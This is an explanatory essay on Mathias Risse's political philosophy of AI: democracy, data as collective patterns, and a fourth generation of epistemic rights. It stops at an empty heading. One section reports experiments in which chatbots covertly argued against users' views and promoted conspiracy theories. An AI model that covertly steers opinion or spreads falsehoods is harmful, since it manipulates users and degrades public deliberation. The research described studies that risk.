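# Mathias Risse on artificial intelligence, democracy and human rights

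## Risse's career and the starting points of the work on AI

Mathias Risse is a German-born political philosopher at the Harvard Kennedy School, where he directs the Carr-Ryan Center for Human Rights. Much of his writing since 2018 has been about artificial intelligence (AI). He asks how AI affects democracy, who should control the data it learns from, what rights people need as knowers and as people whom others know about, and whether a machine could ever have a claim to belong to a political community. His fullest treatment of these questions is the book *Political Theory of the Digital Age* (2023). When Risse began writing about AI, most AI in everyday use performed a single narrow task, such as scoring, sorting or predicting, and his early examples are of that kind.

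### From game theory to global justice

Risse grew up in a village in Westphalia and began studying philosophy and mathematics at the University of Bielefeld in 1990. In describing his training, he emphasizes game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. He wrote his master's thesis on it and worked in Jerusalem with Robert Aumann, a future Nobel laureate, on what players must know or believe about one another for the theory to apply. His doctoral thesis at Princeton, finished in 2000, was about collective rationality, or roughly what it takes for a group to decide reasonably. After two years at Yale, he moved to Harvard in 2002 and became a full professor there in 2010.

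Before he turned to AI, Risse worked mainly on global justice. In *On Global Justice* (2012) he defended pluralist internationalism, a view he summarises in *Research*, an overview on his website. On this view, some of the relations between people are "grounds of justice", and those who share a ground are owed a justification for how certain goods are distributed among them. Common citizenship is a familiar ground. The unusual one on Risse's list is humanity's shared ownership of the earth. A later book on trade, written with the philosopher Gabriel Wollner, centres on exploitation.

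Risse's work on AI includes an idea similar to shared ownership of the earth. By 2019 he was arguing that the patterns in data belong to the many people who produce them together. Unlike the earth, data is made by people, so the argument about data needs its own justification.

As of late 2026, Risse is the Berthold Beitz Professor in Human Rights, Global Affairs and Philosophy and still directs the Carr-Ryan Center. He no longer runs the Program on the Ethics of Emerging Technologies at Harvard's Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics. His personal website lists that post as current, but the ethics centre's *Mathias Risse* lists it as a past role and names him as a member of the centre's Faculty Committee. The Weatherhead Center's *Mathias Risse* says he chairs a research group on the human rights of LGBTQI+ people. He is also writing a book on Indigenous philosophies, which he connects to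 AI because, after asking how new technology changes political thinkers' debates, he went on to ask whose voices those debates had left out.

### Technology at the Carr-Ryan Center

The Center opened in 1999 as the Carr Center for Human Rights Policy and became known for its work on genocide and military intervention. Risse took over in 2018 and started its Technology and Human Rights Program the same year, according to the Carr-Ryan Center's timeline. In *Director's Message*, Risse (2025) listed technology first among his priorities as director, ahead of racial justice and human rights in the United States.

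The occasion for the new programme was the seventieth anniversary, in 2018, of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the list of thirty articles that the United Nations adopted in December 1948. The Center marked the anniversary with a conference on human rights, ethics and AI, whose subtitle referred to challenges for the declaration's "next 70 years". Speakers discussed decision-making algorithms and the trade in personal data, as well as AI more broadly.

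Since then, the programme has worked mostly through researchers and practitioners who join as fellows for an academic year. It had fifteen fellows in 2019, and Risse described some of their projects in *AI & Human Rights* (2019), a Carnegie Council podcast interview. Mark Latonero studied aid agencies that collect data from refugees. Refugees who need food or shelter can hardly refuse to hand over personal details, so the agencies learn a great deal about them, and a mix-up in the records can do serious damage later. Teresa Hodge and Laurin Leonard, a mother and daughter, were building an algorithm to help people find work after prison. Employers usually see little more than a criminal record and a poor credit score, and the algorithm would give them a fuller picture. A blanket rule in favour of collecting less data would help the refugees but not these job applicants, who are harmed because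 employers have too little information about them.

In 2024 the fellowship adopted a theme, "Surveillance Capitalism or Democracy?", which Risse and Shoshana Zuboff directed jointly. Zuboff, who wrote *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), uses "surveillance capitalism" to mean an economy that profits from collecting data on people to predict and steer their behaviour. The Carr-Ryan Center's *Technology and Human Rights* lists fifteen fellows for 2026–27, with Risse and Zuboff still directing the theme.

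The Center also publishes discussion papers and runs public talks. In January 2026 it held a roundtable in Geneva with the UN human rights office on the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Yoder and Gates (2026) report that participants favoured stronger laws in principle but doubted that regulation could keep up with the technology. Participants also worried that victims often cannot work out which company to hold responsible, because designers, data suppliers, investors and users all contribute to a system. The Center's present name, which Harvard Kennedy School announced in April 2025, honours a $10 million gift from the investor Vincent Ryan (*HKS Rededicates Its Human Rights Research Hub*).

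### The agenda of 2018 and 2019

Risse set out the programme's questions in *Human Rights and Artificial Intelligence: An Urgently Needed Agenda* (2019), which divides the challenges into short, medium and long term. He describes the long term, in which people may have to live with machines that are their intellectual and perhaps moral superiors, as highly speculative. It nonetheless came first in the working paper, *Human Rights and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), whose abstract opens with the inviolability of human life and the arrival of sentient machines, whereas the published abstract opens with algorithms that discriminate.

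In the Carnegie Council interview, Risse distinguished between AI, machine learning and big data, which helps explain how an algorithm can discriminate without anyone intending it. His working definition of intelligence is the ability to make predictions and solve complex tasks, and AI is that ability in a machine. Machine learning is the mathematics behind AI, above all methods for finding patterns in data. Big data is the mass of records people leave whenever they use a networked device. Because machine learning depends on these records, any flaws in them carry over into the predictions.

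Parole was one of Risse's examples in a 2018 interview with the Harvard Kennedy School. A program might learn from past arrests to estimate how likely a prisoner is to be arrested again. If the police patrolled Black neighbourhoods more heavily, and so arrested Black residents more often for the same conduct, the program will rate them as greater risks, even if nobody deliberately programmed it to be prejudiced. Parole boards that follow its advice will keep them in prison longer. In 2019, Risse worried that analyses of data from a racist past would shape a racist future.

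Risse also told the Kennedy School that technology affects "the realizability of every single right" in the Universal Declaration. His examples cover many of these rights. Automated advice on parole can affect whether legal procedure is fair. Deepfakes (realistic fake video or audio), automated accounts and internet platforms' rules for removing posts all distort free expression. Militaries are developing weapons that use AI. Governments can watch and score their citizens. Risse thought the technology companies were a couple of generations ahead of what most governments could understand.

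A few examples do not prove a claim about all thirty articles, but Risse supported it in the podcast with a more general point. He said that people in every era have to work out afresh what threatens a given right, and that in this era the answer involves technology. On this reading, the right against discrimination is the same as in 1948, but protecting it now means examining how people collect and analyse data. That seems correct, and it explains why he wanted the whole human rights movement, and not only its technical specialists, to take an interest. It also leaves open whether the old rights are enough once people have reinterpreted them, a question he answers in later work.

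Risse's medium-term concern was work. He granted in 2018 that new technology had nearly always created more and better jobs than it destroyed, and that it might do so again. But it might not, and large parts of the population could be shut out of the workplace because they lack education and training. He thought people whom the economy no longer needs would become "increasingly irrelevant as participants in our political processes", which makes this a matter of human rights as well as economics.

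The interview gives too little argument for how losing a job leads to losing a political voice. Pensioners do not work, yet politicians court them eagerly. The more likely link is bargaining power. Governments and employers have to listen to people whose labour they depend on, because those people can withhold it. If machines could do the work, governments and employers would have less reason to listen, and people would still have the right to vote but less power to back it up. The danger is therefore greatest where a large group suddenly loses its economic power and has no other source of influence.

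Risse saw distributive justice as the remedy. In *Human Rights, Artificial Intelligence and Heideggerian Technoskepticism* (2019), a discussion paper for the Center, he called the human rights movement rather unprepared and asked it to give more attention to distributive justice within and between countries, so that societies "do not fall apart". He also saw benefits in the technology. In the Kennedy School interview, he mentioned health monitoring that catches illness before symptoms appear, and machines that take over enough work to leave people time for friends and study. He said these benefits will reach everyone only if know-how spreads widely, which takes a good deal of international cooperation.

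Risse told the Carnegie Council that both present harms from AI and more distant questions should be on the agenda, because change may come fast enough that people face a futuristic question before they have thought about it. He has little patience with the quarrel between people who say that only the distant questions count and people who call them a distraction.

### Risse's view of the agenda by 2026

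Risse now interviews others as often as he is interviewed. He co-hosts the Center's podcast, *Justice Matters*, and in its episode *Human Rights Day 2025* (2025) he questioned four former US officials about misinformation, state repression and whether international institutions can restrain abusive governments. AI was not among the announced topics. He has given his recent views on it in written commentaries instead.

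One of them, *A Commentary on Why Global AI Governance is Failing Human Rights*, online by May 2026, reviews the 2018 agenda. Risse writes that for regulation to serve human rights, a government must be able to enforce rules on the main developers, have advanced AI within its jurisdiction, and be committed to rights even when they get in the way of the state or the market. He argues that China meets the first two conditions but lacks the commitment, while the United States has the technology but governs it weakly. The European Union has the commitment, as its AI Act shows, but builds few of the leading systems.

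Risse calls this a trilemma, though he concedes that a government could in principle meet all three conditions. Other countries face the hard choice, because they have to decide which of the three blocs to lean towards. He says each bloc meets "at most two" of the conditions, and adds that the United States also has serious deficits in its commitment to rights.

Risse now describes social scoring in China more carefully, though he is no less critical of where it is heading. In 2019 he spoke of a massive social scoring system that China's government was developing. In the commentary, he describes local experiments, compliance systems for companies and national blacklists, and says that Western accounts often mistake these for a single national score.

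He still thinks a worldwide moratorium on the most advanced AI would be sensible, but admits that without an account of how to achieve one, this is a wish and not a prescription. His more immediate proposals are aviation-style compulsory reporting of serious AI failures, a short list of outright bans, and a fund to help poorer countries govern AI. In a further commentary, online by August 2026, Risse argues that disputes over consciousness, responsibility or personal identity have reached what he calls a structural stalemate, in which several positions remain defensible and no argument refutes any of them. Because laws about AI rely on these notions, he wants such laws to carry expiry dates and compulsory reviews, so that a working definition does not become an official truth.

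### Digital lifeworlds and three stages of life

Two borrowed ideas frame Risse's 2023 book. The philosopher Edmund Husserl used "lifeworld" for the everyday world as people experience it together, before any science describes it. Risse took the phrase "digital lifeworld" from Jamie Susskind, a British barrister and writer on politics and technology. It means that everyday world once most of what people do involves devices, networks and data. Someone who drives to work using satellite navigation, reads the news on a phone and pays for lunch with it lives in a digital lifeworld, and leaves data behind at each step. The term presents such technology as part of the setting in which people form opinions, meet one another and vote, which makes it hard to treat as a tool that a person picks up and puts down.

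The other idea comes from the physicist Max Tegmark, whose book *Life 3.0* (2017) also lent its name to Risse's series of talks at the Center, *Towards Life 3.0* (2022). Tegmark sorts life by how much of itself it can design:

- **Life 1.0** only evolves. A bacterium cannot learn a new skill, and its descendants change only over generations.
- **Life 2.0** designs its own learning and culture. A human being can take up a language or a trade, but has to make do with much the same body.
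- **Life 3.0** would design its physical form as well. An example would be a machine that rewrites its own programs and builds itself new hardware to run them on.

Risse uses the scale to separate the political questions that arise while humans are still the only members of political life from those that would arise if they had to share it. The scale does not measure intelligence, so a program that beats every human at chess is no nearer to the third stage if people have to design and build everything it runs on.

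### The plan of the 2023 book

The book has eleven chapters and moves broadly from the first kind of question to the second. After an introduction, chapter 2 discusses the Amish, Christian communities in North America who decide together which technologies to adopt, and begins the argument that technology is thoroughly political. Chapter 3, *Artificial Intelligence and the Past, Present, and Future of Democracy* (2023), extends that argument to democracy and the physical means by which it works.

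The next four chapters are about knowledge. Chapter 4 covers whether there is a right to truth, and chapter 5 covers people as knowers and as objects of knowledge. Chapter 6 is about deepfakes, including uses beyond the notorious ones in pornography and smears. In chapter 7, Risse draws on this material to propose a fourth generation of human rights, for Life 2.0 and for Life 3.0. Chapters 8 and 9 are about the economy of data, first Zuboff's surveillance capitalism and then who has a just claim to what the data reveal.

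The book has no separate chapter on the automation of work, which was central to Risse's discussion of the medium term in 2019. After data, the book covers the meaning of life in a digital age in chapter 10 and the long term in chapter 11, where Risse asks what moral status a machine might have and whether that status would entitle it to political membership.

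## Democracy, technology and the control of data

Risse's argument about democracy starts from "Do Artifacts Have Politics?", a 1980 essay by the political theorist Langdon Winner. Winner thought that devices could be political in themselves, contrary to the common assumption that technology is neutral and only its use matters. He described two ways this can happen. Some devices support different patterns of power depending on their design. A road network helps people get to work, but planners can lay it out so that people in a poor district cannot reach the jobs. Others come with a particular pattern of power. Winner's example is atomic energy, which needs an industrial, scientific and military elite to supply and guard it.

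In *Artificial Intelligence and the Past, Present, and Future of Democracy*, first published as a Carr Center paper in July 2021, Risse says that AI is political in the way roads are, and that it can greatly strengthen democracy, but only if people design it to.

The comparison with roads suits the use of AI better than its development. A city can decide what it wants a benefits algorithm to do, but very few organisations build the most capable systems, which makes their development look more like that of atomic energy. Risse cites the futurist Amy Webb's list of nine dominant companies, six American and three Chinese. AI will remain comparable to roads only if public bodies can obtain good systems on their own terms.

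### The equipment of democracy

Political theorists usually discuss democracy as an ideal or a set of institutions. Risse wants them to consider its materiality as well, meaning the devices, records and communication systems through which people reach decisions together. His main example is ancient Athens. In the sixth century BC, the reforms of Cleisthenes divided the citizens into 139 local units called demes, of 150 to 250 men each, and grouped these into ten tribes that each combined demes from different parts of the region. Every year each tribe sent 50 men, drawn by lot, to a Council of 500, which ran daily business and prepared the meetings of the Assembly of all citizens.

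The Athenians drew lots among thousands of men using an allotment machine, the kleroterion, a stone slab about two feet by three with a grid of thin slots cut into it. Athens was too large for everyone to know everyone else, so officers identified themselves with ceramic tokens that fitted a matching piece kept in a secure place. A water clock limited speeches, and jurors voted with bronze disks. The lottery made it hard for any group to gain power by planning, and the constant turnover brought in knowledge from the whole region. But only a minority could take part. Women had no political role, and enslaved people did much of the work, which left citizens free to attend.

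The printed ballot illustrates Winner's point even better than roads do. American parties used to print their own ballots, with party symbols for voters who could not read. In 1856 the Australian state of Victoria required officials to print the ballots and voters to mark them in secret. Massachusetts adopted this method in 1888, and by 1896 most Americans voted that way. The change in design made elections more honest, because politicians who bought votes could no longer easily check how people had voted. But it also required voters to read, which made voting harder for immigrants, formerly enslaved people and the uneducated poor, and shut some of them out of elections.

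### Why technology has often helped autocrats

For the longer history, Risse relies on the political scientist David Stasavage, who distinguishes early from modern democracy. In early democracy, which existed in many parts of the world besides Greece, a ruler governed with a council or assembly whose members were independent of the ruler. Rulers accepted this where they had little choice. To tax people, they depended on those people to report what they owned or produced, and anyone who disliked the terms could leave. Modern democracy began in Europe and works across large territories. Voters choose representatives in competitive elections but cannot bind them to instructions, and most citizens participate only occasionally.

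Large states face two problems of legitimacy. The state becomes distant, so citizens distrust it. The executive also becomes overbearing, because a large country needs a bureaucracy, which may stop answering to anyone outside it. Risse thinks only technology can ease these problems. In the early American republic, Congress was so cut off from the country that one historian compared its isolation to a quarantine. Better postal services and changes in the newspaper business ended that isolation during the nineteenth century.

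Technological advances have often strengthened autocrats. If officials can judge how fertile a field is, they can tax it without asking the farmer, who then has less bargaining power. Improvements in agriculture also led people to live closer together, where bureaucrats could watch them more easily. Stasavage adds that the order of events matters, because such advances are less likely to harm an established democracy than a country where autocracy is still a real possibility. The historian Yuval Noah Harari is more worried, arguing that democracies did well in the late twentieth century because concentrating information and power in one place was inefficient, and that AI may change this. Risse concludes that modern democracy needs technology, but that technology does not naturally support democracy.

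Stasavage's account of taxation is the most useful part of this history because it explains how a government becomes less dependent on its citizens when it no longer has to ask them for information. Officials can now learn a great deal about people's income and movements from phone records, payments and cameras, without anyone's cooperation. If the mechanism still works as it did with farmers, who holds the data matters to democracy at least as much as how good the software is.

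### Four warnings and a utopia

Risse takes further warnings from four twentieth-century critics of technology. Lewis Mumford argued that the pharaohs built the pyramids with a "megamachine" made of people, in which a few experts held the knowledge and everyone else did regimented work, and that modern industry had rebuilt this machine. Martin Heidegger thought modern technology makes everything appear as a resource. In his example, a hydroelectric plant turns the Rhine into a supplier of water power, whereas an old wooden bridge lets people see a river. Herbert Marcuse blamed entertainment and consumer goods for weakening people's ability to criticise their society. Jacques Ellul went furthest, arguing that modern technology develops by its own laws and that technicians, who never answer to voters, present politicians with the options and then withdraw. Risse accepts that technology could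 go wrong in these ways, but he does not think it has to.

Stefan Kehlenbach (2024), who reviewed Risse's book together with one by Rogers Brubaker, also accuses Risse of determinism, citing his statement that technology "delineates what possibilities of being human are available". That statement is compatible with the comparison to roads, since a road network limits where people can go, but people still decide where to build it. The objection is stronger against Risse's discussion of a general AI that would transform life itself, which is Kehlenbach's main target.

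Risse is just as wary of the opposite vision, which he calls the Grand Democratic AI Utopia. In it, AI has information on everyone's views, briefs voters, makes opponents listen to one another, counts the votes, detects corruption, replaces judges and calls an election when confidence in the government falls too low. This assumes that political questions have a "most intelligent" answer that people have simply failed to put into practice, but intelligence researchers do not agree that there is only one kind of intelligence. Citizens might end up only responding to stimuli. The system would also require an enormous increase in the capacities of the state, and someone could hijack those capacities. Kristen Collins (2024), in another review of the book, reports two more of Risse's reasons. People who concentrate on building such a system may not develop their own ability to rule together, and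 if nobody can explain how the system reaches its decisions, it cannot give citizens the reasons they are owed in a democracy.

The danger of hijacking is the most important of these because it applies to any plan, utopian or not, that puts a great deal of information under public control, including Risse's own plan for data.

### The public sphere and the new evidence on persuasion

Risse uses "public sphere" to mean the networks through which people exchange information and opinions about shared concerns beyond their family and friends. Newspapers and broadcasters once decided much of what circulated there. Social media ended that, producing what the political theorist Archon Fung calls "wide aperture, low deference democracy", in which more ideas get a hearing and fewer people defer to established leaders or journalists. Risse mainly objects to the business model of private platforms.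 They earn money from attention, so their algorithms favour whatever holds it, including falsehoods that confirm what users already believe. They also gather data that lets others target those users. In 2018, it emerged that the British consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had taken the personal data of millions of Facebook users, without their consent, for political advertising.

Risse's remedy is digital public infrastructure, a term he takes from the media scholar Ethan Zuckerman for online spaces that serve civic life as parks and libraries do. These spaces would bring people into contact with those they disagree with as well as those they agree with, and would clearly label synthetic media such as deepfakes. Risse suggests they could be run either by many self-governing local institutions, modeled on Wikipedia's many editors and Taiwan's digital democracy platform, or by a set of publicly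 funded nonprofit corporations. He does not explain why people would leave platforms that entertain them for ones that inform them.

When Risse wrote this in 2021, people worried mostly about AI that chose which messages they saw. Chatbots can now argue with people directly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared them with skilled human persuaders. In the first of four experiments, people rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 15 minutes, and then rated it again. Elite debaters, four of them world champions, moved opinion 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

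The advantage seems to come from sheer quantity. AI replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held AI to roughly human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 36 to 42 per cent of the immediate change in opinion from such conversations remained a month later.

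These experiments put people into conversations designed to persuade them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to ordinary use. They assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. Another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21. Because a chatbot cannot force anyone into an open argument, Velez and colleagues think survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy.

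Together, the results support Risse's emphasis on attention. AI can change minds when people discuss a political question with it, but most people seldom do, so much depends on who can get them into such conversations. The large platforms and political campaigns are the obvious candidates. *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (CBS News, 2026) reported in October that American campaigns were experimenting with AI text messages to hear from more voters and sometimes to persuade them. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the effects are so far hard to find outside experiments. The covert result is not entirely reassuring either. Risse noted that data mining has most potential where small margins decide elections, and a single point could matter there, though the result concerns opinion about one economic policy rather than voting.

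There is also direct evidence that design makes a difference. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had AI models discuss conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about them. The models could raise belief in a theory as well as lower it, with no consistent advantage for the truth. But an instruction to give only accurate information made them far worse at promoting the theories, and one model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to try. The tie between AI and the coached debaters also suggests that design matters, since a platform could limit the length and speed of automated replies. These are design decisions in Risse's sense, and for now private companies make most of them.

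### Political and economic power

Risse also sees both dangers and benefits in how technology affects political power. Governments use AI to track people, and welfare agencies often use it to monitor claimants and restrict their benefits. In 2013 Edward Snowden's disclosures showed how much American intelligence agencies could learn from metadata, the records of who contacted whom and who moved where. But Iceland crowdsourced a constitutional proposal in 2011, and in Taiwan an online process called vTaiwan helped officials, citizens and companies such as Uber negotiate. Risse hopes AI could give politicians a more precise picture of what citizens need and let them communicate with far more voters.

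This hope is hard to reconcile with a finding Risse himself cites. When poorer or middle-income Americans want something different from what the affluent want, their wishes have almost no correlation with policy. This finding relies on data about what each group wanted. Politicians could have used the same kind of data, so ignorance cannot be the main reason they respond to the rich. Better information will do little for poorer citizens unless politicians also have more reason to act on it.

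Risse follows the economist Thomas Piketty, who argues that under capitalism owners tend to pull ahead of people who live on wages. Risse expects AI to add to this inequality by rewarding those who have the skills to build or use it, and control over data could widen the gap further. He draws on Zuboff's work on surveillance capitalism to explain how companies gained that control. At first they collected data largely to improve their services. Google then found that it could use the records people leave behind to predict what they would do next, and sell those predictions. Facebook, Amazon and others followed. Zuboff calls the resulting power over behaviour "instrumentarian", and contrasts the Big Brother of totalitarian states with a "Big Other", the ever-present device that can predict what its user will want. Risse says that both the state and civil society must harness the power of these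 companies for democratic purposes.

### Who should control the data?

People often decide who should own data by comparing it with something whose ownership they already understand. Risse's *Data as Collectively Generated Patterns* (2021) lists several such comparisons, which point to different owners. If data is like oil, the company that extracts it has a strong claim. If it is like labour, companies owe their users wages. Comparing data to intellectual property suggests that it belongs to an author, while comparing it to personhood suggests that it belongs to the individual it describes. If data is like salvage, the companies that recover what users leave behind deserve a reward.

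According to Collins, Risse objects that the comparisons with oil and labour leave out how data connects people. One person's data also reveals things about others, and it is worth little until someone combines it with everyone else's. His alternative starts from the premises that the value of data lies in patterns and that many people generate these patterns together. The book therefore treats data as what the sociologist Émile Durkheim called a social fact, something that no individual's actions produce but that still constrains individuals. Risse concludes that control over the patterns should be collective by default, and that a particular user or company may still have a claim but must justify it against that default. In the book's ninth chapter, *Data as Social Facts* (2023), Risse explains that he means moral ownership, which concerns who ought to have control, regardless of current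 law.

Suppose a live traffic map is built from phones in moving cars that report their positions every few seconds. One stationary phone reveals almost nothing, since its owner may have parked or stopped at a red light. But if two hundred phones slow from 80 to 10 kilometres an hour on the same stretch of road, there is a jam. The map would look the same without any one driver, so a company that paid each driver only for the difference their data made would pay almost nothing, even though the drivers together supplied all of the map's data. Opting out also achieves little, because the missing car's speed can be inferred from the cars around it.

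Some of the data concerns one person. The log of a single phone may show weekly visits to a clinic, and its owner has a strong claim to keep that private. Risse can accept this claim, and elsewhere he defends control over collected data as an epistemic right, but a privacy claim over one log does not give anyone a share in the map.

The two premises are convincing, but the conclusion needs more support, because people often create value together without owning it. Passers-by make a street lively and so increase its cafés' income, yet nobody thinks the passers-by own part of the cafés. Risse draws on Hugo Grotius, the seventeenth-century Dutch theorist who argued that no state could own the high seas. The comparison partly fits, because analysing data does not use it up, just as sailing does not use up the sea. But free seas mainly benefit people with ships, and Grotius was defending the trade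 of the Dutch East India Company. Similarly, free access to data would mainly benefit companies with the computing power to exploit it.

Collective ownership therefore has to include more than access. In his earlier work on ownership of the earth, which also draws on Grotius, Risse holds that co-owners should have an equal opportunity to satisfy their basic needs from what they own together (quoted in Johan Olsthoorn, *Common ownership of the earth and the social contract*). Applied to data, this suggests that collective ownership might also include a claim to some of the benefits. The argument is also stronger if it begins from power. No individual or company has a good claim to all the patterns, and exclusive control would give whoever had it great influence over everyone else. These are sufficient reasons to reject exclusive private control, even if humanity does not literally own the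 data.

### Companies, commons and the state

Companies can reply that the traffic map would not exist if they had not written the software, paid for the servers and worked out how to tell a parked car from a jam. They deserve payment for this work, but that payment need not take the form of ownership. A surveyor who maps a coastline earns a fee and may own the map, but does not own the coast. On this view, a mapping company could charge for its service and keep its code private, but could not stop a city or a rival from studying the same traffic.

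Companies might then have less reason to collect data. Some evidence on exclusive rights comes from the European Union, which gave database makers a special right in the 1990s. Open Future's *The argument against property rights in data* (2021) says that 25 years later there was mounting evidence that the right had not increased access to data or its use, and had become another obstacle. This counts against a new property right in data, but it does not show how much data companies would collect if they had to share it.

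A harder problem is deciding who would act for the collective, or even who belongs to it. Boston's traffic patterns come from people who drive there, but the patterns in a language model come from a vast number of writers, most of whom have never heard of one another. One answer is a data commons, which Open Future (2022) would place under the democratic oversight of a trusted community. *Embedding European values in data governance* argues for public commons in particular. Beatriz Botero Arcila, in *Who Owns Generative AI Training Data?*, also favours governing data more collectively, with some exceptions to protect privacy and security. A traffic commons might let a city plan bus routes from the combined speeds on each road without letting anyone outside the commons look up a single journey.

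Risse's proposal conflicts with his own warnings if the government itself runs the commons. The records that reveal a traffic jam can also reveal who drove to a demonstration. A state with such records for the whole population would have the kind of capacity that he fears someone could hijack, and by Stasavage's reasoning it would also need its citizens' consent less. Moving data from a company to a ministry could therefore leave people worse off, because a ministry has police powers that a company lacks. Leaving the data with companies does not reliably protect people either, since Risse describes how partnerships with private firms have helped the police and the military to track people.

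Collective control of data is compatible with democracy only if the body that holds the data is independent of the government that wants to use it. Early democracies secured similar independence through councils whose members the ruler could not remove at will. A data commons could protect its trustees in the same way and choose some of them by lot from the people whose activity produces the data, as Athens chose its Council. It could also keep combined patterns and delete the individual records behind them, leaving less to seize. Risse's idea of many local institutions suits this design better than a single national body would, although small institutions may struggle to bargain with very large companies.

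## Epistemic rights: protecting people as knowers and as the known

Risse wants to add several "epistemic rights" to the human rights tradition, including control over collected data. These rights protect people both when they seek information and when others seek information about them. When the United Nations adopted the Universal Declaration in 1948, nobody could store and search records of what most people did all day. Governments and companies can now do this, and Risse (2021) argues in *The Fourth Generation of Human Rights* that people therefore need stronger protection as knowers and as "knowns".

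### Four roles

Risse defines an epistemic actor as any person or entity that takes part in a system of information exchange by seeking or revealing information. He chose "actor" for its theatrical sense of someone who performs a script others wrote. A student writing an essay, for example, follows rules about what counts as a good source that she did not make and can hardly change alone.

Everyone has four roles of this kind. A woman with back pain, for example, is an individual knower when she reads about treatments online. She acts as part of a collective knower when she tells a friend to distrust an untested miracle cure, because she is helping to maintain the standards by which her society judges information. Most people fill this role passively, by going along with existing standards. She is an individual known because her clinic keeps a scan of her spine. This role covers privacy,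 including what other people may reveal about her. Finally, she is part of a collective known because her searches and purchases help to show how people with back pain behave. A company can use that pattern to guess which other shoppers have back pain, even if they have told nobody.

In a paper on deepfakes, Risse and Catherine Kerner analyze epistemic rights using a standard legal method that breaks a right into parts. For example, a patient who has taken a medical test is free to ask for the result, and the clinic has a duty to tell her. She can release the clinic from that duty if she would rather not know, but the clinic cannot change these arrangements on its own. Her rights as the known also let her decide who else may learn the result. An epistemic right covers only the information, so it does not entitle her to treatment.

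### What infopower adds

The French philosopher Michel Foucault called an era's structure of thought its "episteme". It consists of what counts as knowledge and the rules about how to inquire and who may do so. He thought all of this reflects who holds power. The philosopher Colin Koopman calls the present system the "data episteme", and the power people exercise through it "infopower". Foucault described how prisons, schools and hospitals made people compliant through routine. On Koopman's account, people now also fit themselves to the categories of databases, for example by maintaining an online profile. Fitting in benefits some people and deprives others.

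These ideas draw attention to harms that involve neither deception nor invasion of privacy. A bank's loan form might ask for an employer and a monthly salary. Someone who earns a decent living from irregular work has no accurate answer to give, and the bank may turn her down. The harm stems from the choice of what the form records. In *Knowing and Being Known*, Risse (2023) pays special attention to self-knowledge, which can change in a similar way, for instance when people rely on a watch to judge how well they slept.

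Foucault's work also raises a problem for Risse, who wants governments and companies to act against falsehood. If power shapes what counts as knowledge, it also shapes what counts as falsehood.

### The gap in the Universal Declaration

The writer H. G. Wells campaigned for a universal declaration of rights, and his draft included a right to knowledge. It promised everyone "easy and prompt access to all information necessary" for judging current events. Risse finds epistemic rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948, although the word "knowledge" does not appear in it. Article 12 protects individuals as the known, against arbitrary interference with their privacy and attacks on their reputation. As knowers, individuals have freedom of thought (Article 18), freedom to hold opinions and to seek and share information (Article 19), and a right to education (Article 26). For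 people as collective knowers, Risse points to the right to take part in cultural life and share in scientific progress (Article 27), and to the cultural rights in Article 22. Article 22 is weak support for his reading, because it is mainly about social security.

Risse finds nothing in the declaration that protects people as collectively known. Later laws have done more to protect people as individually known. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, in force since 2018, protects personal data but does not cover anonymous information. An insurer could learn from anonymous records that people who buy a certain mix of groceries make more claims, and then raise its prices in districts where that mix sells well. People there would pay more because of a pattern that they helped to reveal and had no say over, even though nobody's personal records had leaked.

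### A fourth generation of rights

In the late 1970s the Czech jurist Karel Vasak divided human rights into three generations, matching them to the French Revolution's liberty, equality and fraternity. The first consists of civil and political rights, such as free speech and a fair trial. The second consists of economic, social and cultural rights, including rights to work, housing and health care. The third consists of rights that nobody can exercise alone, such as a people's right to self-determination. Each generation adds to the earlier ones without replacing them.

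Risse ties a fourth generation of human rights to digital lifeworlds for two reasons. First, digital lifeworlds emerged only after people had formulated the first three generations. Second, if Life 3.0 ever comes, it will plausibly come out of digital lifeworlds, so they are a good place to start thinking about the rights people would need among more intelligent beings, including a right to exercise human intelligence. Risse also has a political motive. He thinks China adapted party rule to the new technology, while the democracies failed to adapt their institutions and ended up with surveillance capitalism.

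Other writers have used the label "fourth generation" for different things. The lawyer Radhika Coomaraswamy argued that the fourth generation had to be about women's rights, and the Italian philosopher Norberto Bobbio connected it to the integrity of people's genetic inheritance. Risse's first reason does not settle the matter, because genetic engineering is also recent. But Risse has to justify each right by what it protects, so none would be weaker without the label.

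### Four values and six additions

Risse looks for missing rights by asking what four values require in each of the four roles. The values are welfare, autonomy (making one's own decisions), dignity (treatment that does not humiliate or infantilise) and self-government (control over leaders). He adds rights for only six of the sixteen combinations, because he thinks existing rights and the others on his list cover the rest.

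| Role | Value | What Risse adds | Nearest existing right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual knower | Welfare | Stronger education, including digital literacy | Article 26 |
| Individual knower | Autonomy | Measures by governments and companies against systematic falsehood | Articles 18 and 19 |
| Part of the collective knower | Autonomy | A part in designing the data episteme | Articles 22 and 27 |
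| Individual known | Autonomy | Protection of personal data, and education about why it matters | Article 12 |
| Individual known | Dignity | Protection from abusive synthetic media | Article 12 |
| Part of the collective known | Self-government | Substantial, broadly shared control over collected data | None |

For the borrower with irregular work, helping to design the data episteme might mean being able to challenge the categories on the bank's form. In the book version of the argument, *The Fourth Generation of Human Rights* (2023), Risse also includes a right to be forgotten, which would let people have certain information made harder to find through internet searches.

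Risse presents the list as a manifesto and says it needs refinement. He seems mistaken to leave one combination empty, the dignity of people as collectively known. He apparently adds nothing there because control over the data would protect it, but a majority that shares control of the data could still publish crime figures in a way that humiliates a minority.

### Is there a right to truth?

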